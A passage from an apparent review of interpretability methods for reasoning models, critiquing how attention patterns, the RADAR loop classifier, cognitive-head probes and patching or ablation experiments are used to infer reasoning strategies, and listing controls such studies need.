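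### One task, many patterns

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers on a task simple enough to prove results about. The models had to continue sequences from a Dyck language, which consists of balanced brackets of several types, with a limit on how deeply they could nest. After "( [ ]", for example, the only bracket left to close is "(".

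The textbook procedure for matching brackets keeps a stack of open brackets, adding each new one and removing it when its closing bracket appears. A head that attended only to the last unmatched bracket would fit this procedure. In "( [ ]", it would put all its attention on "(". Earlier researchers had observed such heads.

But a head that attends equally to all three brackets can pass the same information to the rest of the network. If the value vectors for "[" and "]" are exact opposites, they cancel, leaving only a third of the vector for "(". A later normalisation step then rescales it.

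Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer transformers whose first layer records only each bracket's type and depth. If s(a, q) is the attention score that a bracket a receives when the text ends in a closing bracket q, then for every matching pair:

s(open, q) − s(close, q) = the same value for every q

Softmax turns a fixed difference in scores into a fixed ratio of weights. If an opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its closing bracket, the two cancel when the closing bracket's value vector is twice as long and points in the opposite direction. Under some technical conditions, a model must have this balance to predict optimally on sequences of any length, and a suitable model that has it can predict optimally. A great many attention patterns, including uniform ones, meet the balance condition.

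These patterns also occur in practice. When Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models in the standard way, those with at least 97% accuracy typically did not show the stack-like pattern. Models whose attention came closer to satisfying the balance condition tended to generalise better.

This is a serious problem for any dictionary that translates attention patterns into strategies. Someone who looked for the stack-like pattern would conclude that most of these models lacked a procedure for matching brackets. In all the optimal models in the theorem, matched pairs have no net effect, but this depends on the attention weights and values together. Norm-weighted attention wouldn't reveal it either, because it would give each of two cancelling contributions a positive length.

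The patterns at the two extremes may reflect different strategies, looking up a bracket and cancelling pairs, but the many patterns in between have no obvious boundary where one strategy becomes the other. The result is less of a problem within a single model, because its value vectors come from fixed parameters. A pattern might reliably accompany a strategy in that model even if the same pattern means something else in another.

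### Moving attention in generative models

Dangal and Shakya tested whether changing attention changes behaviour in models that generate text. They started from the idea that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model retain information from earlier in a text. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every layer and head, then checked whether performance declined less with distance in the text.

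With a constant of 2, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, not 16–24% of all the model's attention. The behavioural results were:

- GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement.
- OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at longer ones, for a net effect near zero.
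- LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two random seeds.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention reflects the computation more than it drives it. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that giving function tokens more attention everywhere doesn't help. The attention these tokens already receive might be necessary even if adding more has no benefit.

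The intervention's effect is also puzzlingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, so in a single head where function tokens had 30% of the attention, their share should rise to about 76%. The reported increase was at most 24%. Dangal and Shakya measured it only at a distance of five tokens, and acknowledge that at longer distances a sink or other effects might have absorbed the change.

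In a second experiment, they gave models four invented facts about different names and checked whether the right name ranked above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance:

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens back | Right name first at 10 tokens | Right name first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
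| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

They present the comparison between LLaMA and OPT as their best evidence that the decline in attention doesn't predict retrieval. But OPT's attention fell less and it retrieved more, which would be expected if the decline did predict retrieval. A comparison of three models that also differ in size and design can't establish whether it does. Their view has better support within LLaMA and OPT, where retrieval improved with distance while attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

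Two other studies found that attention didn't track behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it complied, while attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five interventions in 36 matched cases. The intervention that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only one with an effect received less.

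Both studies averaged attention over heads, which can hide a difference in a single head. If one of 32 heads put 0.32 more attention weight on an instruction, the average would rise by only 0.01. These results are good reasons to distrust averaged attention, but they don't rule out that particular heads behave differently when a model succeeds.

### What attention is good evidence for

Despite these limits, attention weights are part of the computation that produces the model's output, unlike an explanation the model writes afterwards. They can also suggest where to look. If a head attends to the previous deduction in one marble solution and to a premise in the other, a researcher can test that head and those two positions instead of the whole network. Kadem and Zheng defend attention maps on these grounds, as a source of hypotheses that need an intervention to confirm them.

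Eggen and colleagues keep the attention weights but multiply each one by its gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as that weight changes, and use only the positive gradients. A weight of 0.9 with a gradient of 0.1 then scores 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.5. Unlike the length of a value vector, the gradient takes later layers into account. But it describes small changes, so it can be misleading about the effect of removing a connection entirely. Dropping negative gradients also hides evidence against an answer.

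Attention can support some claims about a trace by itself, but a strategy label needs more:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This head gave most of its attention to the previous deduction | The weights |
| The previous deduction supplied most of this head's output | The weights and the value vectors, including their directions |
| The model used the previous deduction to write the next one | A change to that information, with the expected change in the next line |
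| The model was following a supposition | An intervention for which supposition following and chain construction predict different results |
| The same pattern indicates the same strategy in another model | The same tests in that model |

Low weights can be more informative than high ones. A weight of 0.001 on a vector of length 5 contributes only 0.005, so if every head in every layer gives the previous deduction almost no attention, the model probably isn't using it directly. The model could still receive the information through a token in between, so even weights this low can't rule out supposition following.

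## Training a classifier on attention and checking what it learned

Attention weights may predict which label a model's trace will get even if they can't explain how the model reached its answer. A classifier can use any measurable difference between the labelled groups, including one that has nothing to do with reasoning. For example, if all the looping traces in a study come from one kind of prompt, a classifier that detects that kind of prompt will appear to detect looping.

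RADAR, the classifier in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, is a useful example because it is simple enough to describe in full and has separate published results for each dataset.

### How RADAR works

RADAR sorts traces into four states. The labelling rules count reflection episodes, which are passages where the model checks, revises or restarts earlier work:

- **Direct answering:** the model reaches a definite answer without any reflection episodes.
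- **Effective reflection:** the model reaches a definite answer after one to five episodes that make progress.
- **Excessive reflection:** the model goes through more than five episodes and adds little after it already has a complete candidate answer.
- **Persistent looping:** the model repeats nearly the same words until it reaches the limit of about 16,000 tokens.

The rules don't depend on whether the answer is correct, and both marble solutions would count as direct answering. But a strategy classifier could use the same measurements and would have the same problems.

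Prompt attention share is supposed to measure how much of the current token's attention falls on the prompt. However, the published formula adds up the attention on the last prompt token and everything after it, which is almost entirely text the model has generated. The researchers also explain the results inconsistently, attributing looping to a shift toward recent output in one place and to strong attention to the prompt in another. These inconsistencies have little effect on accuracy, because the prompt's share and the output's share add up to 1, apart from the last prompt token, and the classifier would make the same predictions from either share with the sign reversed. But they leave it unclear whether a looping model attends more to its prompt or to its own output.

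The other measurement, cross-context token similarity, compares how attention is distributed over the same tokens in the prompt and in the output:

similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |q_prompt(v) − q_output(v)|

Here q_prompt(v) is token v's share of the attention that falls on the prompt, and q_output(v) is its share of the attention on the output. The sum covers tokens that occur in both the prompt and the output. Suppose "blue", "white" and "red" have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the prompt and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the output. The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the similarity is 0.7. RADAR averages this similarity over the model's layers.

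The sum leaves out tokens that occur in only one of the two texts, so the similarity depends on how much vocabulary the texts share. If the shared tokens receive only 10% of the attention in each text, the similarity can't fall below 0.9. Two texts with no shared tokens would have a similarity of 1, though the researchers report that this never happened.

RADAR summarises these measurements in three features:

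1. The slope of a straight line fitted to the prompt attention share over the trace so far.
2. A summary of the token similarity so far, which the text describes as an average and the formula gives as a maximum.
3. The logarithm of the number of tokens generated so far.

After standardising the features, the classifier computes a score for each state and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax:

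p(c) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / Σ exp(w_k · z + b_k)

The vector z holds the three features, w_c holds three weights for state c, and b_c is a constant. The sum runs over all four states k. The classifier has only 16 learned numbers.

The researchers tested RADAR on five open reasoning models and nine datasets. Its mean micro-F1 was 89.8%, and scores for individual models ranged from 84.3% to 93.8%. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every trace has exactly one label.

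### Recognising the dataset instead of the state

Each state's training examples came from a single dataset, so the state is confounded with the dataset. Direct answers came from GSM8K (grade-school math), effective reflection from GPQA (graduate-level science), and excessive reflection and looping each from its own set of adversarial prompts.

Suppose there are four states with 100 traces each, drawn from four datasets of 100 traces, and a classifier can recognise only which dataset a trace came from. If each state has its own dataset, the classifier can label all 400 traces correctly. If every dataset supplies 25 traces of each state, it scores 25%. If 70 of each dataset's traces belong to one state and 10 to each of the others, with a different main state for each dataset, it scores 70%. An accuracy of 89.8% would therefore be strong evidence if every dataset supplied all four states equally,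 but much weaker evidence if each state had its own dataset.

RADAR's features could easily carry information about the dataset. If a model spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, a 100-token prompt would receive 9% of the attention after 1,000 generated tokens, and a 1,000-token prompt would receive 50%. The researchers correct for prompt length in their plots and when they adjust attention, but they give the classifier the uncorrected slope. Token similarity could also differ between datasets because some kinds of question share more words with their answers.

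The tests on new datasets are some evidence that RADAR didn't just memorise the four datasets it was trained on. Five of the nine test datasets supplied no training examples, and on four of these RADAR's accuracy was 96–100% for every model. On the fifth, a set of econometrics questions, it was only 48–68%. Also, most examples in each new dataset again had the same label, so RADAR may instead have learned to distinguish easy questions, hard questions and adversarial prompts.

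Some adversarial prompts failed to cause a loop, and the researchers labeled the resulting traces as normal, either direct answering or effective reflection. These traces are a more revealing test because they separate the kind of prompt from the outcome. RADAR correctly classified 18.2%, 0% and 0% of them on three models when they came from the prompt set that had supplied the training examples of excessive reflection. Its average confidence on them was highest for excessive reflection, so its predictions followed the source of the prompt rather than the label.

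The classifier did better on the dataset that had supplied the looping examples. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it correctly identified 80% of the traces that looped and 85% of those that didn't. Differences between datasets can't explain this result, but trace length might, since a trace has to reach the token limit to count as looping.

For GLM-4.7-Flash, RADAR labelled every failed case from the first of these prompt sets as excessive reflection. The researchers argue that it had detected real over-reflection that never turned into a loop. In one trace they show, the model calculates the correct weight of a bag of sweets but then keeps suggesting that the question contains misprints. Their explanation is plausible, since their definition of excessive reflection doesn't require a loop. If they are right, the "normal" label was wrong for these cases, and it may have been wrong for the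 other models too.

The published accuracy for this group is 100%, although the same prediction counts as an error for the other models. The published percentages are consistent with 25 traces per test dataset. If that is the correct size, GLM's overall score of 93.8% includes these predictions as correct, and counting them as errors would lower its score to about 83% and the five-model average to about 87.5%.

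### Length and unfinished traces

The classifier takes the token count as a direct input, and that count is closely related to the labels. Depending on the model, direct answers averaged 639 to 1,385 tokens and effective reflection averaged 1,528 to 2,702. A looping trace runs to about 16,000 tokens, so a rule based only on length could identify most finished loops.

The researchers reply that RADAR flags traces too early for length to be the explanation. In traces where an adversarial prompt succeeded, the combined probability of excessive reflection and looping passed 50% after an average of 61 to 997 tokens, depending on the prompt set. Many normal answers are longer than that. This is a good argument that RADAR doesn't simply detect long outputs. However, a classifier that recognises the kind of prompt would also be expected to flag these traces early.

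A classifier with length as its only feature would show how much the attention features add, but the researchers don't report one. In their ablations, they vary the confidence threshold and the choice of layers but don't remove any of the three features.

RADAR also learns from prefixes, the opening parts of a trace, and each prefix gets the label of the complete trace. If a model reasons usefully for 5,000 tokens and then starts to loop, even its first 100 tokens are labeled as looping. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier predicts how a trace will turn out, which is useful for stopping runaway output. But a rising probability of looping may only mean that the classifier has more evidence about the outcome, not that the model has changed state.

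Prefixes of the same trace also count as separate training samples, although they are far from independent. Suppose a test set contains eight prefixes from each of 50 traces, and a classifier gets 90% of the 400 prefixes right. Treating the prefixes as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the classifier is always right or wrong about all eight prefixes of a trace, the correct standard error is 4.2 points.

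A more serious problem, called data leakage, arises if prefixes of one trace are in both the training and the test data. The first 480 and the first 512 tokens of a trace have nearly the same features and the same label, so a classifier could succeed by memorising the trace. The RADAR paper doesn't state whether all the traces of a problem were kept on the same side of the split. RADAR has only 16 learned numbers and can't memorise many traces, so leakage probably matters less here than the link between states and datasets. It would matter more for a neural network trained on thousands of attention features.

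### Adjusting attention to prevent loops

The researchers also used a program that changed the attention weights in selected layers to resemble those in normal traces when RADAR predicted excessive reflection or looping with enough confidence. The share of responses that looped fell from 37.0% to 27.2% on average across the five models. Accuracy on normal questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%.

The effect varied a lot between prompt sets. On the set that supplied the looping examples for training, looping fell from 34.4% to 12.8%. On a set RADAR hadn't trained on, it fell only from 60.8% to 52.8%. Missed detections probably don't explain the smaller drop, because RADAR identified every looping trace from that set, usually long before the repetition began. The attention pattern may accompany those loops without doing much to sustain them.

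On one model, the researchers compared their method with two others:

| Method | Responses that looped | Accuracy on normal questions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| RADAR's attention adjustment | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| Steering the model's activations | 37.3% | 66.4% |
| Blocking any repeated sequence of three tokens | 0.0% | 58.4% |

Blocking repetition prevents loops almost by definition, regardless of how it affects the reasoning, and it lowers accuracy by eight points. Steering did slightly better than RADAR on both measures.

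The attention adjustment is decent evidence that attention contributes to some loops. Comparing it with random changes of the same size would strengthen the evidence, because almost any disturbance might get a model out of a loop. Even then, the result would not be evidence that the four labels are accurate.

### Cognitive heads

A classifier can also use the outputs of attention heads, which depend on value vectors as well as attention weights. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025), Zhang, Wu and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs distinguish linear steps, which continue the solution, from non-linear ones, which check it or try something else. They split traces at blank lines, recorded every head's output at the end of each step and trained a separate probe for each head. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, some probes were more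 than 85% accurate. The researchers call the heads with the most accurate probes "cognitive heads".

The labels depended on keywords. A step counted as non-linear if it contained one of ten phrases, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "another approach". A program that searches for these phrases would therefore be 100% accurate, so no attention head could outperform this text-only baseline. A head could do well just by carrying information about the word "Wait" to the end of the step.

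As a check, Zhang, Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure at randomly chosen tokens, and accuracy was near chance. This suggests that the signal is specific to the ends of steps, but it doesn't rule out the keyword explanation. The random split also allowed steps from the same trace to appear in both the training and test data.

In the steering test, Zhang and colleagues averaged each head's outputs over non-linear steps and subtracted a multiple of that average while the model was writing. In one example, the solution took 17 steps without steering, 12 with non-linear reasoning suppressed, and 45 with it amplified. All three answers were correct. Over 100 problems, steering the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes changed the number of steps, while steering the 7% with the least accurate probes had little effect.

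So the selected heads influence how much the model checks and reconsiders. But cognitive heads were more common in deeper layers, so the two groups may differ in how directly they affect the output. Control heads from the same layers would make a fairer comparison.

Steering could also work mostly by changing vocabulary. One test is to compare it with a method that only makes words like "Wait" less likely. On one set of competition problems, penalising such words shortened the small model's average response from 8,951 tokens to 8,069 and left accuracy at 72.5%. The full steering method, CREST, shortened it to 5,584 tokens and raised accuracy to 90.0%. On a larger benchmark, MATH500, the average lengths were closer, at 4,414 tokens with the penalty and 4,106 with CREST. Steering therefore seems to do more than remove a few words.

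The best results came from steering about 38% of all heads, which fits poorly with the idea that a small specialised group controls this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues chose that percentage using a set of competition problems, then reported results on the same set.

### Heads for eight cognitive functions

*Cognitive Mirrors* uses a finer set of labels. The researchers had GPT-4o break 570 questions into 3,402 subquestions and label each with one of eight functions, such as retrieval, recalling knowledge, calculation or logical reasoning. Human annotators checked the labels. The researchers then had a model answer the subquestions and trained a probe to predict each function from the outputs of the model's attention heads, averaged over the five most important tokens in each answer. Finally, they estimated how much each head contributed to the prediction.

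These labels are hard to separate from the kind of task. The answer is usually a number for a calculation and a phrase from the text for a retrieval question, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting a number, even if the model used the same heads in the same way for both.

The researchers tested the heads by reducing their outputs almost to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing random heads left 84.7% of retrieval answers about the same, while suppressing the retrieval heads left only 8.2% about the same. The researchers call this measure accuracy, but it measures agreement with the model's original answers, not whether the answers are correct.

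The heads were less specific than their names suggest. Suppressing Llama's knowledge-recall heads left 75.3% of retrieval answers about the same, so retrieval didn't depend much on them. But suppressing the retrieval heads disrupted knowledge recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads: 33.3% of recall answers stayed about the same with the retrieval heads suppressed, and 38.4% with the recall heads suppressed. By a second measure of similarity, suppressing the recall heads was more disruptive. In a smaller Llama model, suppressing random heads disrupted calculation more than suppressing the calculation heads.

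Amplifying heads gave similar results. On 100 school mathematics problems, amplifying the calculation heads added at most two correct answers in each of four models, and amplifying the heads for understanding meaning worked about as well.

One example shows how these functions differ from strategies. A model with its calculation heads suppressed was given two equations with two unknowns to solve. Its output described a sound plan, to multiply the equations so that one unknown would cancel, but included the error 4 × 27 = 100. Suppressing the heads had disrupted one type of step, calculation, but left the strategy recognisable.

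### A study with stronger controls

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler explanations much more thoroughly. GPT-5 labeled passages in mathematical traces with eight operations, including recall, deduction and arithmetic. The probes mainly used the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which the heads and feed-forward networks add their outputs, so the results aren't about attention heads alone.

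They compared the probes with classifiers that received only a passage's position in the trace or only its words. The scores are average AUCs, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Model | Position only | Words only | Model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

In every model, the activations gave better predictions than the words alone. But the words accounted for between 76% and 90% of the improvement over guessing, so reporting only the last column would make the probes look far more informative than they are.

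Jeong and colleagues ran several other checks:

- Probes trained on Qwen3-8B's original traces scored 0.938 and 0.948 on two datasets they hadn't seen.
- On passages containing words typical of a different operation, the average score for the same model was still 0.919.
- When the researchers compared passages with similar words but different operations, the probes clearly favoured the operation for five of the eight labels. The evidence was weaker for recall, algebra and arithmetic.
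- The same method worked much less well on a Harry Potter novel with labels such as question, assertion and speculation. Averaged over layers, it scored 0.551, compared with 0.936 for reasoning operations. The labels for the novel may simply have been harder to predict, but this does suggest that the method doesn't find strong structure in just any set of labels.

For Qwen3-8B, 14 of 608 questions appeared in both the training and test data, but this remaining leakage is probably too small to explain the results.

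A bigger limitation is that the text classifiers used word counts from one passage, while the activations came from a model that had also processed all the text before that passage. Blocking the first token of an operation from attending to the previous 30 tokens made its activation match the operation less well, so this earlier context matters. A fairer text baseline would be a separate language model given the same question and trace. If it predicted the labels as well as the activations did, the activations would contain no detectable information about the operation beyond what a good reader could infer from the text.

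The probes also recognised operations almost as well when the model made a mistake in them (0.955) as when it did not (0.971). They seem to detect what kind of step the text expresses, whether or not the model carries it out correctly.

### Controls for a strategy classifier

A classifier trained to recognise strategies from attention would need at least these controls:

- **A question-only baseline.** This classifier sees the question but none of the trace. If it does as well as the attention classifier, the labels may only reflect the kind of task.
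- **A length-only baseline.** It gets the number of tokens in the prompt and in the trace. Researchers should also compare traces of similar length.
- **A text-only baseline.** It should get the same text that the model had read, including the earlier steps.
- **Shuffled labels.** Researchers retrain the classifier on randomly reassigned labels and check that its accuracy falls to chance. They should shuffle whole traces, so that all the prefixes of a trace keep the same label.
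- **A split by problem.** All traces, rewordings and prefixes of a problem belong on the same side.
- **A split by dataset.** The test dataset should be new and should contain several strategies, or recognising the type of question may be enough.
- **A split by model.** Summary features such as attention distance can be tested directly on a new model. Individual heads have no fixed counterparts in other models, so researchers have to repeat the whole procedure, as Jeong and colleagues did with Llama-3-8B.

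A classifier that recognises only datasets would pass the shuffling test, as would the rule that labels every sentence containing "check" as verification. In the example with 400 traces and a separate dataset for each state, the classifier scores 100% with the real labels and about 25% after shuffling. Shuffling labels within each dataset would expose the problem. All the labels in a dataset are the same, so shuffling them would change nothing and the classifier would still score 100%.

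The best data for the marble problems would be many solutions by one model, with both strategies used on every problem. The attention classifier would then have to identify the strategy correctly in the traces where counting the word "if" gets it wrong.

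## Testing labels by intervention and with known strategies

A classifier could pass every control for length, wording and dataset and still detect something that the model doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argues that a probe's ability to predict a property from a model's activations is no evidence that the model relies on that property. For example, a probe may predict a sum by adding two numbers that the model represents but never adds.

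*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares what a probe uses with what affects the model's answer. The researchers took a model's activations just before it answered "True" or "False" and used a sparse autoencoder to split them into features. They ranked the features by how much a probe relied on them, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference between the two answers. The results suggest that many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the answer.

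### Changing one number inside the model

To test a strategy label, a researcher needs a prediction that depends on the strategy. A model that adds 3, 8, 2 and 5 from left to right computes 11, then 13, then 18. A model that adds in pairs computes 11 and 7 (3 + 8 and 2 + 5), then 18. If a researcher changes the 7 inside the model to 9, pairwise addition gives 11 + 9 = 20. Left-to-right addition doesn't use the 7, so the answer stays 18.

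The prediction holds only for the strategies under comparison. Adding from right to left passes through 7 and 15, so it also gives 20 when the 7 becomes 9. Several changes together can separate all three:

| Change inside the model | Left to right | Right to left | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 becomes 13 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 13 becomes 15 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| 7 becomes 9 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 becomes 17 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
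| 2 becomes 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Only pairwise addition depends on both the 11 and the 7. The last row doesn't help identify a strategy, because every procedure depends on the 2. Many ablation experiments likewise show that a model needs some information but not how it uses it.

If changing the intermediate values never affects the answer, the model might be using another procedure, such as first adding 8 and 2 to make 10. Or the researcher might have changed a copy of the number that the model doesn't use. For example, Shalev Merin could read a country at a position where replacing it had no effect.

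Making the intended change is also difficult. A researcher could run the model on 3, 8, 4 and 5, where the last two numbers add to 9, and patch activations from that run into the original one. But if the patch carries the 4 instead of the 9, the answer becomes 20 under any strategy. As a control, the researcher could patch from a run on 3, 8, 4 and 3, where the last two numbers still add to 7. If the patch carries only their sum, the answer stays 18, and if it carries only the 4, the answer becomes 20.

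A patch that carries both numbers separately produces the same total as one that carries their sum, so no choice of list can distinguish the two. The researcher would need other evidence, for example that the patched activations don't contain the individual numbers.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Amnesic probing removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. In the simplest case, the researcher removes whatever lies along the probe's direction:

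h′ = h − (w · h) w

Here h is the activation vector and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), removing the component of h along w leaves (0, 4). Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers often train a new probe on what remains and repeat the procedure.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four things to check before concluding that a model uses a property:

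1. The model's activations contain the property.
2. The model performs worse without it.
3. Removing the same amount of random information does less harm.
4. Adding the property back brings performance close to the original level.

These checks work for a property that the model needs, but performance is a poor measure of a strategy, because a model that can no longer add in pairs could add from left to right and still answer 18. A better test would be whether changing the 7 still affects the answer.

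Removing the information a probe identified tests whether a behaviour depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes patching as a test of whether that information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Steering is more like patching than removal, but the added vector does not have to resemble anything that occurs in a normal run.

All three methods can do general damage. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful interventions may remove a property more completely but also disrupt more of the model's other representations. Researchers then can't easily tell whether the behaviour changed because the property was removed or because of the other disruption. They can compare the intervention with random changes of the same strength, a control that RADAR's adjustment of attention lacked, and check that unrelated behaviours remain intact.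 If they intervene on heads, the control heads should come from the same layers as the targeted heads, which the study of cognitive heads did not ensure.

Steering can also damage a model's output in ways that are hard to detect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered small language models with vectors from sparse autoencoders. In some conditions, the variety of words fell to about a third of its normal level, but a standard check for loops and very short outputs missed the damage because the models were recycling phrases in ways that it didn't count as loops.

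Removing heads can also mislead because the model may compensate for the loss. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studied models that process images and text. Zeroing the three heads in Gemma-4-26B with the largest effect on judging relations reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. When the model wrote a chain of thought with the same heads zeroed, its accuracy returned to 100%. The heads do matter, since removing them did more harm on a set of visual puzzles than removing three random heads. But a claim that the model judges relations with these heads would be true only of its direct answers.

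Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed that features can compensate for one another. They chose three features in Qwen3-1.7B associated with philosophical and introspective language. When they suppressed any one of them at moderate strength, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three, it kept the layout of a recipe but sometimes filled it with meaningless codes. A strict search found such codes in 7 of 72 responses across six prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers steered in random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount. They also tried five other sets of three features and found no codes in 360 responses.

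The random directions and the other feature sets still damaged the text in other ways. A random direction is therefore a useful comparison for a particular kind of damage, but it does not show how an undisturbed model behaves.

Zeroing a head, or blocking all attention to a sentence as in the suppression test from *Thought Anchors*, can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Patching in activations from a real run is usually safer because each activation has occurred before, but even then the combination may be new.

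### Patching a method or patching an answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested whether particular attention heads control if a model follows its reasoning or a memorised answer. They used multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. In one condition, they added a false hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion, to the end of the model's reasoning trace. In the other, they fine-tuned the model to memorise a wrong answer.

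The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each head's output to predict whether the intervention had succeeded. In R1-Llama-8B, the best heads were in the middle layers, 12 to 16. Wang and colleagues took the top 5% of heads and patched them between the original model and the fine-tuned one:

| Patch | Result | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model into fine-tuned model | Restores the original answer | 87.2% | 5.3% |
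| Fine-tuned model into original model | Produces the memorised answer | 89.5% | 2.1% |

The effects are large in both directions, so the heads clearly carry something that affects the output. Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads control the competition between reasoning and retrieval. But the patches came from runs on the same question in which the model gave the answer the researchers were trying to produce. The heads might carry that answer and have no role in choosing a method.

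Patching from a different question would test whether the selected heads carry an instruction to follow the reasoning or carry an answer. Suppose the correct answer to one question is A, but the fine-tuned model has memorised C. The researcher patches in the selected heads from the original model's run on another question, which it correctly answered B. The fine-tuned model should return to A if the heads carry the instruction, and choose B if they carry an answer.

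The labels are also questionable. A model that accepts an expert's hint is labeled as following its reasoning, although deferring to an expert isn't much like solving the problem. The false hints succeeded less often on mathematics and logic questions than on other subjects, which Wang and colleagues interpret as greater confidence in the original reasoning. But if the hints' success rate measured how much the trace affects the answer, a lower rate should mean that reasoning had less influence.

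They also found that models that had memorised a wrong answer sometimes wrote a trace that led logically to it. This was more common in models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's traces than in those trained by reinforcement learning. As with planted hints, an annotator working from the text could label the method in such a trace even though the answer probably came from elsewhere, in this case from memory.

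*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) comes closer to testing a strategy in the strict sense. In its problems, a model gets facts and rules, both written with capital letters, and must decide whether a conclusion follows. The model can search for the conclusion breadth-first, using the oldest known facts first, or depth-first, using the newest fact first. For example, when the model knows A, K and F in one problem, a breadth-first search would use A next and a depth-first search would use F.

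The prompt contains worked examples that follow one of the two procedures. To find the heads responsible for the choice, Nguyen and colleagues made a second version of each prompt whose examples followed the other procedure, with solutions of the same length. They ran the model on the altered prompt, restored one head's activations from the original run, and measured the effect on the next token:

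effect = P(original token, with the head restored) − P(original token, without restoring it)

For example, if the altered examples reduce the probability of A to 0.20, and restoring one head raises it to 0.35, that head has an effect of 0.15. Nguyen and colleagues averaged this effect over many pairs of prompts. They used the same method for simpler parts of the task, such as finding a fact or choosing a rule. Heads specialised in retrieving facts and rules made up about 3% of the total, and higher layers contributed more to combining information and following the overall search procedure.

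The researchers also removed the heads they had found. Performance fell sharply on two deduction benchmarks but only slightly on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. But this test can't show that the heads carry out a particular search procedure, because a model that can't find facts or match rules would fail whichever procedure it used.

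The swapped examples are better evidence about the strategy, but they also have a simpler explanation. Known facts appear in a list, and in the example above the oldest fact comes first and the newest last. A head that copies the first or last item would produce the same effect without tracking the search. Shuffling the list while marking when the model learned each fact would test this. It would also help to check whether patching changes the whole solution from breadth-first to depth-first, since a single changed letter might not affect later steps.

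### Labels that describe the wrong thing

Interventions can also show that a head or feature affects the model's output without confirming that its label is right. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* examines everyday questions, such as where a painting is after Ali, who is south of it, turns around. For each question, the researchers wrote three versions that changed a relation relevant to the answer, such as "north" to "south", and three that changed irrelevant content, such as "painting" to "mountain", which gave 2,730 pairs of original and altered questions. They patched each head's activations from the altered question into the original and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if patching had more effect when the relation was changed, and content-sensitive if it had more effect when the irrelevant content was changed.

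They then zeroed growing numbers of heads from each group in gemma-4-12b and measured how well its answers tracked human accuracy. Removing content-sensitive heads quickly weakened this match. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones. In a regression across the numbers of heads removed, the content-sensitive group differed from the abstraction-sensitive group by 0.20 and from random heads by 0.21, with standard errors of 0.015. Across 15 models, the corresponding differences were 0.138 and 0.124.

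People are very sensitive to irrelevant content too. In a question where Ali turned on the stove while coffee stood on the table, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder, but under 1% answered correctly when the coffee was replaced with stew. The ablation results are decent evidence that content-sensitive heads help models reproduce such patterns.

These results are weaker evidence that the models use pattern matching rather than an abstract procedure. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where removing a head can disrupt more of what follows, while the random heads came from anywhere in the rest of the model. The two groups of heads could also contribute to one procedure, since solving the problem requires knowing both what is north of Ali and that it is north. Abstract information might also be spread over many heads, in which case removing a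 few would do little even if the model relied on it.

*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) distinguishes between heads from which a property can be read and heads that affect the output. The researchers asked models for direct answers to mathematics problems. For each head, they computed a "correctness direction", which is the difference between its average activation just before the answer on problems the model got right and on problems it got wrong.

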